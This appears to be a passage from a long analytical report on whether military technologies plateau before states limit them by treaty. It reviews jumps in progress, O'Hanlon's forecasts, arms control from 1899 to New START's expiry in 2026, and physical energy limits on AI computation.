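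Grace (2020) adds in *Discontinuous progress in history* that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be a sign that faster progress will follow. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check.

### Why weapons suddenly crossed the Atlantic faster

In 1919 a modified bomber made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and the speed at which a military payload could cross jumped by 351 years' worth of progress at the previous rate. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years, and the bomber was about four times as fast as the best of them. But the airspeed record did not jump that year. Aircraft had been getting faster fairly steadily, but until then none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed, so their gains in speed didn't count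 on this measure. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aircraft had been able to cross at its top speed of about 30 miles per hour, it would have been only about six years of progress ahead of the liners.

The jump of about 500 years in 1957 had a similar cause. According to Grace, a ballistic missile must reach at least about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, even by the shortest route. Gradual improvements in rockets could not affect the record until rockets reached that speed, which was far above that of any aircraft.

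Both jumps were therefore partly predictable. The fastest Atlantic crossing times improved slowly with liners and then leapt, but an observer who also plotted the range of aircraft, or later the speed of rockets, could have anticipated the competing technology. To judge how long a ceiling will matter, a forecaster should look at other technologies that might do the same job, including those that still do it badly.

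### The dispute over which measure to use

Nuclear weapons produced the most striking military jump, but only on some measures. Explosives had improved about fourfold in the roughly one thousand years before 1945, from about half as effective as TNT to about twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were 2,250 times as effective as the best earlier explosives, equivalent to between five and six fourfold gains. At the old pace, that would have taken more than 5,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and estimates about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

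The cost of the explosive power tells a different story:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent (2014 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | 5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | 10,500 |
| Early nuclear bomb, cost of making one more | 16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, including development and factories | 111,000 |

On this measure the first nuclear weapons brought no clear improvement, but the evidence is thin. The figure of 16,800 relies on an anecdote in which the pilot about to bomb Nagasaki told an admiral that the bomb had cost about $25 million. The figures for conventional explosives leave out the cost of the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts also very roughly estimates $400 a ton for a recent American plan, which would mean that the large savings came later.

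Neither measure includes the cost of delivering the bombs to the target. Grace (2015) points out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that one aircraft could deliver a nuclear bomb, while delivering the same power in small bombs took many aircraft and crews, which probably cost much more than the bombs themselves. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online essay, estimates that nuclear bombing cost about as much per person killed as firebombing during the war, even with the development programme included, and was about ten times cheaper by 1950.

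Grace suspects that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for every small improvement. The wider investigation gives this some support. Features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. But most of the jumps came from ships, tall structures, bridges and Atlantic crossings, so the pattern may not extend far beyond them.

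A more basic problem with her suggestion is that anyone who tries enough measures can probably find one that rose smoothly. A claim that progress is smooth "on the measure that matters" therefore means little unless someone chooses the measure in advance. Energy per kilogram was also not an arbitrary measure, because it determined whether a single aircraft, and later a single missile, could destroy a city. The change in 1945 was immense for a government deciding whether to go to war, even though it was small for a finance ministry buying explosives.

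### O'Hanlon's forecast for 2000 to 2020

AI Impacts studied past jumps, whereas O'Hanlon tried to forecast which military technologies would change and which would not. In the 1990s many American defence writers believed that a revolution in military affairs was imminent. They often cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and argued that rockets, ground vehicles and much else were starting to improve at a similar pace. Some wanted the United States to cut its existing forces to pay for new kinds of weapon.

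O'Hanlon tested their claim in a book published in 2000 by rating 29 technologies on how far they would advance by 2020. For each one he considered what physics allowed, read the research literature and consulted experts, including some at American weapons laboratories. He chose a period of twenty years because many weapons take about that long to develop, so a forecaster can see much of the future by looking at what laboratories are working on. He used three grades, which he admits are subjective:

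| Grade | Meaning | Technologies with this grade in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Performance improves by a few per cent, or at most a couple of tens of per cent | 19, including ships, explosives, fuels, jet engines, rockets, missiles, armour, stealth and most sensors |
| High | Forces can do battlefield tasks far better, perhaps by 50 to 100 per cent | Chemical sensors, biological sensors, radio communications, laser communications, robotics, radio-frequency weapons, nonlethal weapons, biological weapons |
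| Revolutionary | Forces can do important battlefield tasks that they could not even attempt before | Computer hardware, computer software |

In 2018 he graded his own forecast:

| Grade in 2000 | Moderate in 2018 | High in 2018 | Revolutionary in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (19) | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High (8) | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolutionary (2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

He raised missiles and radar from moderate to high, and robotics from high to revolutionary. He lowered seven other technologies from high to moderate. Detectors for chemical and biological agents, for instance, were still often slow and unwieldy, and most could test for only one agent at a time. He left the other 19 of the 29 grades unchanged and gave himself an A-minus.

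O'Hanlon's forecasts of slow progress did best. The newest American aircraft carrier is about as fast as the ones before it, explosives have improved by a few per cent at most, and fuels have barely changed. The forecast for jet engines is harder to judge, because they now use about a third less fuel, which is more than "a couple of tens of per cent" but less than 50 per cent. Infrared sensors have up to 100 times as many pixels as twenty years earlier, but O'Hanlon kept their rating at moderate because infrared light still cannot pass through water or metal any better than before. His grades, like the jumps that AI Impacts found, depend on the choice of measure.

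O'Hanlon's overall score is less impressive than it looks, because predicting "moderate" for all 29 technologies would have matched 24 of the 2018 grades, five more than he did. That approach would have missed all three revolutions, two of which he foresaw, so counting correct grades undervalues what he got right. Still, slow progress was easy to predict, and none of his eight "high" forecasts was correct. His account mentions no independent check of the 2018 grades.

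O'Hanlon names robotics and cyber vulnerability as his real failures. On robotics, he had rated computers, sensors and aircraft parts separately, and so underestimated what they could do together. He also failed to foresee that the wars after the attacks of September 2001 would give American forces urgent reasons to use drones. He correctly predicted that computers would improve enormously, but did not foresee how carelessly militaries would build them into everything, giving opponents a way to attack. Cyber vulnerability was not among the 29 technologies, so this miss does not count against his score, though he thinks it may concern the most consequential development of the period.

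### The forecast for 2020 to 2040

O'Hanlon's *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* repeats the exercise with ten more categories, including AI, offensive cyber operations, satellites and batteries. He concluded that military technology might well change faster and in more important ways between 2020 and 2040 than in the previous twenty years. He expected computers to drive this change through robotics, cyber operations and AI, and thought that lasers and similar weapons, hypersonic missiles and new materials could play supporting roles. As of 2026, less than a third of the period has passed, so any check of the forecast is provisional.

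Launch costs had already begun to fall by 2018, when O'Hanlon judged that the cost per pound of reaching orbit had stayed about the same since the Saturn rockets of the Apollo programme. He thought reusable rockets might soon reduce it. A Saturn V launch cost about $185 million in 1969, or some $1.3 billion in 2018 money. The rocket could lift 120 to 140 tonnes, so the cost was roughly $9,000 to $11,000 per kilogram in 2018 money. In 2018 SpaceX was advertising its partly reusable Falcon 9 for $62 million, or just under $4,000 per kilogram with a load of about 16 tonnes.

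The advertised price has since risen to about $70 million, a small fall after inflation. SpaceX's own costs have probably fallen much further, because it has flown some boosters more than thirty times. It launched 21 rockets in 2018 and about 165 in 2025, most of them carrying satellites for Starlink, its communications network. Ukraine's army has depended heavily on Starlink during its war with Russia. O'Hanlon was right to expect a change, but the main military effect so far has come from the number of satellites SpaceX can afford to launch, while other customers pay nearly as much as before.

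Drones are the new forecast's clearest success. O'Hanlon counted some 20,000 uncrewed vehicles of all types in the Pentagon's inventory. Ukraine's government said the country made more than two million drones in 2024. These figures exaggerate the difference, since many of Ukraine's drones are small, cheap and meant for a single flight. But in 2018 O'Hanlon described drones as important mainly in niches. In Ukraine, they have since taken over much of artillery's work near the front.

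Each side in the fighting there also keeps finding ways to counter the other's technology. Both jam the radio link between the other's drones and their pilots. Engineers responded with drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre, which is immune to jamming but adds weight and limits range. They have also fitted some drones with software that recognises the target and steers the drone over the last stretch without a pilot.

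AI is the third test, and that software is one of the better examples. It lets a cheap drone finish an attack after losing its radio link, which probably meets O'Hanlon's definition of revolutionary for one narrow task. AI agents can also now carry out cyberattacks with little human help. O'Hanlon's expectation that progress in computers would extend into AI has therefore held up, but it was so cautious that little could have contradicted it. It is harder to say how much AI has changed the results of battles, because the armed forces that use it publish little about how it performs.

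### Telling a ceiling from a pause

Whether a flat curve stays flat depends on why it is flat. The most durable cause is a law of nature, provided the law covers every case. O'Hanlon's forecast that the oceans would stay opaque to light and radio waves rested on such a law, and it has held. The limit that physicists predicted for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, proved wrong. As Grace recounts, they took a successful 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and a year later another did so above 90 kelvin. The theory explained the materials known at the time, but physicists had wrongly extended its limit to all others.

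O'Hanlon's method works well for engineering ceilings because a new alloy or coating usually spends years in laboratories, where forecasters can look for it, before it reaches a weapon.

High costs can stall a technology well short of its physical limits. The propellant for a Falcon 9 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the advertised price. Most of the cost of a traditional launch came from building a large rocket and discarding it after one flight. An analyst in the 1990s could have worked out that launch costs had room to fall, but not which company would cut them or when.

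Sometimes a military technology stays below what is feasible because nobody has wanted more. In 1918 the German army shelled Paris from about 75 miles away with a gun whose shells rose 25 miles into the air. The previous height record that Grace knows of was about one mile. She suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but nobody had thought it worth building. Its shells were small and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city, so it was useful mainly for frightening the city's residents.

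Pauses caused by weak demand are the hardest to forecast from engineering, because demand can return within months. Armed forces had shown little interest in arming drones for years before American engineers first fired a missile from a Predator, in a test in February 2001. By that October, American forces were using armed Predators in Afghanistan.

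## Ceilings set by treaty, and whether they need a natural one

Lack of demand can leave a weapon undeveloped for years, and so can an agreement between states. One explanation of when states reach such agreements, the maturity thesis, rests on two premises:

1. States accept a limit on a weapon only when they expect no decisive gain from developing it further.
2. When a technology levels off, states stop expecting such a gain.

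The thesis concludes that arms control follows maturity, so that states limit a weapon after it has stopped improving and rarely before.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the two premises. A state might expect no decisive gain from a weapon that is still improving, because its rivals would match every improvement or because the weapon isn't very useful. If that happens often, states could limit weapons long before the weapons mature.

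The thesis can be tested against history. If it is right, the quality a treaty limits should already have stopped improving when states sign. That quality should also stay roughly the same after the treaty ends, because nobody would gain by raising it.

### The Washington Treaty of 1922

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Battleships had been growing quickly since 1906, when Britain's *Dreadnought* made older designs obsolete by carrying ten heavy guns instead of four.

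| Ship | Date | Displacement (tons) | Largest guns (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought* (Britain) | 1906 | 18,000 | 12 |
| *Orion* (Britain) | 1912 | 22,000 | 13.5 |
| *Queen Elizabeth* (Britain) | 1915 | 27,500 | 15 |
| *Nagato* (Japan) | 1920 | 33,000 | 16 |
| N3 design (Britain, not built) | 1921 | 48,500 | 18 |
| **Treaty limit** | 1922 | 35,000 | 16 |
| *Yamato* (Japan) | 1941 | 64,000 | 18.1 |

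The largest warship designs became about 2.7 times as heavy in fifteen years, though the figures are approximate because navies measured displacement, or a ship's weight, in different ways. A shell's weight rises with roughly the cube of its calibre, so an 18-inch shell would weigh about 3.4 times as much as a 12-inch one.

Battleships were therefore far from a technical ceiling in 1922. The limit was even lower than the displacement of a ship already built, the British battlecruiser *Hood*, which was finished in 1920 and displaced about 41,000 tons. The negotiators had to make an exception for it.

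Money mattered more. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy, and Britain was deep in debt from the war. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of past attempts to limit weapons, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) write that a primary motive for signing was to avoid a costly naval arms race. Each government could expect the others to match whatever it built, so larger ships would cost a great deal without making it stronger than its rivals. The states saw no decisive gain in the technology, which fits the first premise of the maturity thesis, but the technology was still advancing, which does not fit the second.

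The treaty also limited battleships to a total of 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy, and it largely stopped new construction for ten years. Between 1922 and the mid-1930s, the five navies finished only two new battleships designed after the treaty, both British. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was 83 per cent heavier than the treaty had allowed.

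The thesis depends on what states expect, and most admirals in 1922 still thought battleships would decide the next naval war. This weakens a reply that a defender of the thesis could make, that battleships had already reached a usefulness ceiling because gunners could rarely hit anything at the ranges that bigger guns made possible. American aircraft did later sink the *Yamato*, but that doesn't show what states expected in 1922.

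The treaty moved the competition to cruisers, the next largest warships. It limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a navy could have. Most cruisers of the time displaced about half as much and carried 6-inch guns, but all five navies soon began building new ones up to the limit. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on numbers. The London treaty of 1930 limited the total cruiser tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan, and allowed them 18, 15 and 12 cruisers with 8-inch guns respectively. Japan responded with the *Mogami* class, which each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, just within the rules for light cruisers. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced these with ten 8-inch guns on each ship.

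Some of the money and steel also went into aircraft carriers. The United States and Japan each converted two unfinished battleship or battlecruiser hulls into large carriers. The treaty may therefore have hastened the change that made battleships obsolete.

*Arms Control is Getting Harder*, a post on a military affairs blog, credits the treaty's early success partly to how easily an outsider could measure a battleship. Its size and guns were visible, so the treaty included no inspections. The post contrasts this with ballistic missiles, whose accuracy, decoys and command systems an opponent cannot judge from outside. But a battleship's weight was harder to judge than its guns. Germany, which accepted the same 35,000-ton limit in a separate agreement with Britain, declared that the *Bismarck* weighed 35,000 tons when it weighed more than 41,000.

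### Bans that came before the technology

In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years. No army had a balloon it could steer reliably, and the Wright brothers would not fly for another four years. William Crozier, an American delegate, had asked for the time limit. He argued that balloons were then too inaccurate to be useful but might later become precise enough to shorten wars.

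The delegates were therefore giving up something they didn't expect to want during the five years of the ban. When states renewed the ban in 1907, airships and aeroplanes were improving quickly, and Germany, France, Japan and Russia did not sign. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and German airships began bombing Britain in 1915. The ban covered a technology at the very start of its development, and it failed as the technology improved.

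The rules that replaced it also failed, partly because states found them hard to follow. A 1907 convention prohibited the bombardment of undefended cities, but its drafters did not foresee how easily bombers would get past defences. Britain and Germany both began the Second World War by bombing only military targets, but a rule that a navigator can break by accident is unlikely to last through a war. As Lamberth and Scharre recount, this restraint collapsed after German crews bombed central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin in return.

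The ban on blinding lasers has done better. States agreed to it in 1995, when armed forces had hardly begun to use these weapons and engineers could still have made them lighter, cheaper and more powerful. By then China was offering one for export, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted one, which the Pentagon cancelled that autumn. The ban did not cover lasers for other purposes, such as measuring distance and guiding bombs, and these kept improving.

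Lamberth and Scharre list other limits that states agreed to before the weapons existed in significant numbers, including bans on placing nuclear weapons in orbit or on the seabed and on using the environment as a weapon. They suggest that an early ban can be easier because armed forces do not yet rely on the weapon for their defence. If so, a weapon's maturity can make a ban harder, because by the time a useful weapon stops improving, armies have bought it in large numbers and trained with it.

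But early bans don't always hold. Lamberth and Scharre also count biological weapons among the successes, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for nearly twenty years after signing the 1972 convention.

A defender of the maturity thesis can explain some of these cases by saying that the banned weapons promised little military gain. This keeps the first premise but gives up the conclusion, because maturity is only one reason states may expect little from a weapon. They may also expect that it will work badly, that something else will do the job better, or that soldiers on both sides will suffer from it equally.

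### Missiles and missile defences

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. One of them froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The United States kept its 1,054 launchers on land, and the Soviet Union could have about 1,600. The limits on submarine launchers were 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

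The United States had stopped adding land-based launchers in 1967, five years before it signed the agreement, but the Soviet Union was still building them when it signed. For the United States, the agreement therefore confirmed a level it had already chosen.

SALT I set no limit on how many warheads each missile could carry. In 1970, the United States began deploying the Minuteman III, whose three warheads could strike separate targets, before the Soviet Union had tested such a system. During the talks, the Americans proposed a ban on testing and deploying multiple warheads, with inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet delegation proposed a ban on producing and deploying them that allowed tests. The American proposal would have kept the Soviet Union from catching up, while the Soviet one would have let it develop the technology during a halt in American deployment. Neither government pressed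 hard for a compromise.

By 1978 the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and had fitted 31 submarines with 496 Poseidon missiles, which usually carried ten each. Those 1,046 launchers could deliver about 6,600 warheads without exceeding the frozen total of launchers. The Soviet Union began deploying multiple warheads in the mid-1970s, on larger missiles.

Krause (1991), in *Post-Helsinki Conventional Arms Control*, calls SALT I a noteworthy failure for this reason. Continued improvements in accuracy, differences in how much weight each side's missiles could lift, and multiple warheads left the United States fearing that a first strike could destroy its land-based missiles. SALT I limited the number of launchers, which one of the two governments no longer wanted to increase, but did not limit the qualities that were improving fastest. In that respect it is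 good evidence for the maturity thesis.

The gap also existed for a practical reason, since satellites could count silos but could not see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979, dealt with this by counting every missile of a type that had flown with multiple warheads as if it carried them. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments largely followed it for several years.

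The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also from 1972, limited missile defences. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, reduced to one site in 1974, and banned the development of systems based at sea, in the air or in space. Missile defence was immature at the time. Interceptors were too inaccurate to hit a warhead directly, so they carried nuclear warheads, whose explosions could blind the defenders' own radars.

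The opponent could also overwhelm the interceptors cheaply. Even if all 100 worked, they could stop only 100 warheads, the load of ten Poseidon missiles. Both countries could see little gain in building more. The United States closed its only site in 1976, within months of completing it.

The treaty ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew under President Bush. Eric Edelman, a former American defence official writing in 2021 for the think tank CSBA, traces this to the spread of missiles to new countries. North Korea's test of a long-range missile in 1998 alarmed Washington, and President Clinton tried and failed to amend the treaty to allow a small defence. Interceptors had also become accurate enough to destroy a warhead by collision. Defending against a few North Korean missiles was much easier than defending against thousands of Soviet warheads, so missile defence now offered some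 gain, though it had offered no decisive one in 1972.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is harder to reconcile with the thesis. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, including the Pershing II, one of the most accurate ballistic missiles in the world. The United States had deployed it only four years before signing, and nothing suggested that such missiles had stopped improving or being useful. The Soviet government wanted the Pershing II eliminated because it was so fast and accurate.

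But both countries could still reach the same targets with missiles on submarines, ships and aircraft. These substitutes probably made the ban easier to accept, even though the banned missiles were far from any natural ceiling.

China, Pakistan and other countries that had not signed the treaty kept building missiles of these ranges. Russian officials complained about this from 2005, and a joint Russian and American attempt to extend the treaty to other countries failed. According to CSBA, Russia apparently decided around 2008 to develop a missile that broke the treaty. The United States withdrew in 2019 after years of trying to persuade Russia to comply.

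### Limits on nuclear tests

Two limits on nuclear tests fit the maturity thesis better. The first came in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, starting in 1976. By then American designers had spent more than a decade working on smaller warheads that could share a missile, so neither country gave up much.

The threshold limited only what designers could test. The W88 warhead, which the United States later developed for the Trident II missile, yields about 475 kilotons, more than three times the largest test the agreement allowed. Designers tested such weapons at reduced yields and calculated how they would perform at full yield.

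Enforcing the threshold also meant measuring the yield of an explosion thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists used a formula of this form:

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant a depends on the rock. The rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, which raises a by about 0.35. An analyst who applied Nevada's value to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.9, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of about 440. American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations during the 1980s. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and the results supported the view that geology explained most of the difference.

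In 1996 states completed a treaty banning nuclear test explosions of any size. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests by then and the Soviet Union more than 700, so both had reliable designs and a large store of data. France finished its last series of tests in January 1996, and China held its last test in July, less than two months before the treaty opened for signature. India, which had tested only once, in 1974, refused to sign, objecting that the treaty would preserve the advantage of the existing nuclear powers. India tested again in 1998, and Pakistan also tested that year.

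As the thesis predicts, states with mature weapons accepted the test ban, while a state that still had much to learn from testing rejected it. Better computers also made the ban easier to accept, because designers could replace some explosions with simulations. But mature designs were not enough to bring the treaty into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, although its designs were no less mature than before.

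### Telling military uses from civilian ones

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) offer an explanation that does not depend on the technology's maturity. A state that accepts a limit needs to know whether the other side is cheating, but the inspections that would show this can also reveal secrets. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the difficulty of this problem depends on two features of the technology.

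The first feature, called distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. If military and civilian uses look alike, states need closer inspections.

The other feature is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Nuclear weapons have a few specialised uses and are kept in separate facilities, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Aircraft are used much more widely, and an inspector who visits a factory to count one type may learn about many others.

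To test their theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 weapons technologies that states have used since the start of the Industrial Revolution. They rated each as high or low on both features and studied what happened when states considered limits. Five of the technologies changed category as they developed, so the list contains 29 episodes. Counting the outcomes they report gives this result:

| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
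|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | 1 |

States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes in which the uses were easy to tell apart, but in only 4 of the 11 in which they were hard to tell apart. In three of the 18, victors imposed the agreement on defeated countries. Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

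The effect of integration is much less certain. Chemical and modern biological technology have the same ratings, with narrow military and wide civilian uses, yet Vaynman and Volpe place chemicals in the narrow group and biology in the wide one. If chemicals moved to the wide group, states would have reached agreements at similar rates, in 2 of 5 narrow cases and 2 of 6 wide ones. If biology moved to the narrow group instead, the figures would be 4 of 7 and 0 of 4. Integration may still influence the form of an agreement, since states tended to rely on their own intelligence or to restrict inspections when a technology was widely used.

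The data also have more general weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe did the rating themselves, and they counted agreements that limited little or that states later broke. They explain in their online appendix that they left out components and supporting technologies, including computer chips and high-performance computers. No state had seriously considered limiting these, so including them would have made the theory look better than it deserved.

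Technologies that changed category are the best test of this theory against the maturity thesis, because each can be compared before and after the change. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and for space flight, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, Soviet space rockets had become larger and were launched from well-known sites, while missiles sat in separate silos. American intelligence could tell them apart, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on SALT I.

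A change in the balance of missiles could explain why talks failed in 1964 and succeeded in 1972. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, which had little reason to accept a freeze that kept it behind. By 1972 the two were much closer to equal. Ceilings on speed and range can't explain the different outcomes, because missiles had already reached them before 1964.

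In space, by contrast, agreement became harder as the technology matured. In 1967, when satellites were still new, the superpowers and other states agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. American officials thought they could identify an orbiting bomb without inspections. But a spacecraft that could reach a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and by the 1980s companies and armed forces depended on satellites for many purposes.

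Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American space shuttle as one, while the Americans feared that ordinary Soviet satellites might carry hidden ones. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could help but would reveal too much sensitive information.

States included drones in an agreement while armed forces were their main users, but reached no agreement on them after 2006, when civilian models had become common. Progress made agreement harder for both satellites and drones because it brought more civilian uses.

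### Military value and political will

Scharre and Lamberth explain whether limits on weapons succeed or fail by how much states want them and how practical they are. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting the political or military order. A limit is more practical if its terms are clear, states can both follow it and check that others do, and few states need to agree.

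Scharre and Lamberth build on Sean Watts's earlier list of six factors and Rebecca Crootof's list of eight. Watts and Crootof both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. Watts also finds that weapons already in wide military use tend to resist regulation. This again counts against the maturity thesis, because such weapons are often mature.

A weapon's value strongly affects whether states will accept a ban on it. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but most states have banned chemical weapons and no nuclear-armed state has accepted a ban on nuclear ones. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this difference to the unique political value of nuclear weapons.

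The comparison also shows that the maturity thesis is ambiguous. A state that expects no benefit from a bigger warhead may still depend completely on the warheads it has. A ceiling on further gains can therefore help states agree to stop improving a weapon, but it gives them no reason to abolish it.

Once states have agreed to a limit, they comply largely because they fear retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. They conclude that fear of retaliation matters more than whether an agreement is legally binding.

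Their factors are easier to apply to the past than to the future. In 1899 nobody knew how valuable aerial bombing would become. A historian who knows that a ban failed may also be quicker to conclude that the weapon was valuable.

Other scholars argue that a government that wants an agreement can overcome most technical obstacles, while one that doesn't will always find an obstacle to cite. In Krause's version of this argument, scientists, armed services and arms makers push for new weapons, but states pay for them and can therefore stop. He rejects the ideas that weapons development simply responds to threats and that technology advances by a logic nobody can control. But he worries that states often limit only numbers. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed each country to replace an old tank or aircraft with a better one, so the balance it created could disappear without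 anyone exceeding a limit.

The way treaties have ended supports the political view. CSBA's paper attributes the decline of arms control after the late 1990s to the spread of nuclear weapons, worsening relations between Russia and the United States, Russian violations and the rise of China. These causes can explain the decline without a sudden advance in American or Russian weapons.

But politics alone doesn't explain which weapons states limit. In June 1979 the American and Soviet governments signed SALT II while failing to agree on anti-satellite weapons. Relations between them were the same in both talks, so something about the weapons must have made the difference. Explaining treaties by political will also risks circular reasoning, because it is easy to infer that will from the fact that states signed.

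A technology's maturity appears to help states agree to treaty limits, but to be neither necessary nor sufficient. It made limits on launchers and nuclear tests easier to accept. But states also limited battleships, intermediate-range missiles and blinding lasers, which had not matured. They kept treaties only while they could check each other's compliance and thought the terms were worthwhile.

### The end of New START

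New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It expired in February 2026. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) lists its terms. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and heavy bombers. It could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, and could inspect the other's territory up to 18 times a year. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it carried, so a country could have more than 1,550 weapons ready.

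If treaty limits depended mainly on saturation, New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads should have been easy to keep. Higher yield had stopped being useful half a century earlier, missile range and speed had levelled off by about 1960, and published accuracy figures had barely changed since 1990. In September 2022 the United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia 1,549, both within the limit.

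The treaty broke down for other reasons. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and did not resume after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to Kommersant's *How the American "Best" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026), Moscow offered to keep the main limits for a time after the treaty expired, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China. Six months after the treaty expired, the two countries were not holding talks on the subject.

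China's new silos also mean that American planners who want to target them have a use for more warheads, even if each warhead is no better. The number of warheads can therefore still grow after their quality plateaus, and New START limited that number.

Nothing has replaced the treaty. The declaration in which Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to talks on nuclear risks in November 2026 set no timetable and did not mention negotiations to reduce arsenals, as Reuters reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently rejected three-way talks with the United States and Russia on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. The United States and Russia still follow some older agreements meant to prevent misunderstandings, such as those on giving notice of missile launches.

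The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China could start by joining that practice. As a later and much more ambitious step, all three countries could promise to keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The paper cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would be unlikely to pass 700 even if it put a missile in every launcher it has.

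China might accept such a promise because it would have to give up little. But like SALT I, the promise would leave all three countries free to put more warheads on each missile. An American Trident II carries four or five warheads on average and has room for eight.

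## Physical and resource limits on AI

Missiles had reached their limits of range and speed years before governments agreed to restrict them. AI could reach a limit in how much computing a machine can do with a given amount of energy, in how many machines people can build and power, or in how much capability extra computing adds. Reaching one of these limits would not mean reaching the others. A company that can't get more chips, for example, can still write software that does more with the chips it has.

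### Energy per calculation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that a computer must give off when it erases a bit, a single 0 or 1. Before the erasure the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let that disorder vanish, so it passes into the surroundings as heat:

least energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

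Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound. *Quantum technologies need a Quantum Energy Initiative* (2021) puts the energy needed to switch a bit in an ordinary chip at 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about 3,500 times the bound. One arithmetic operation takes many such switches. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that the H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip at the time, performed about 1.4 trillion operations on 16-bit numbers per joule, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each. Such an operation turns two 16-bit numbers into one, so it discards about 16 bits, for which Landauer's bound is roughly 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The H100 used about 15 million times as much.

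Much of the energy goes on moving data around. By the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit operation, and fetching one from memory takes over thirty times as much. To estimate how far the present kind of chip could improve, they therefore added the cost of charging wires to the cost of switching transistors:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

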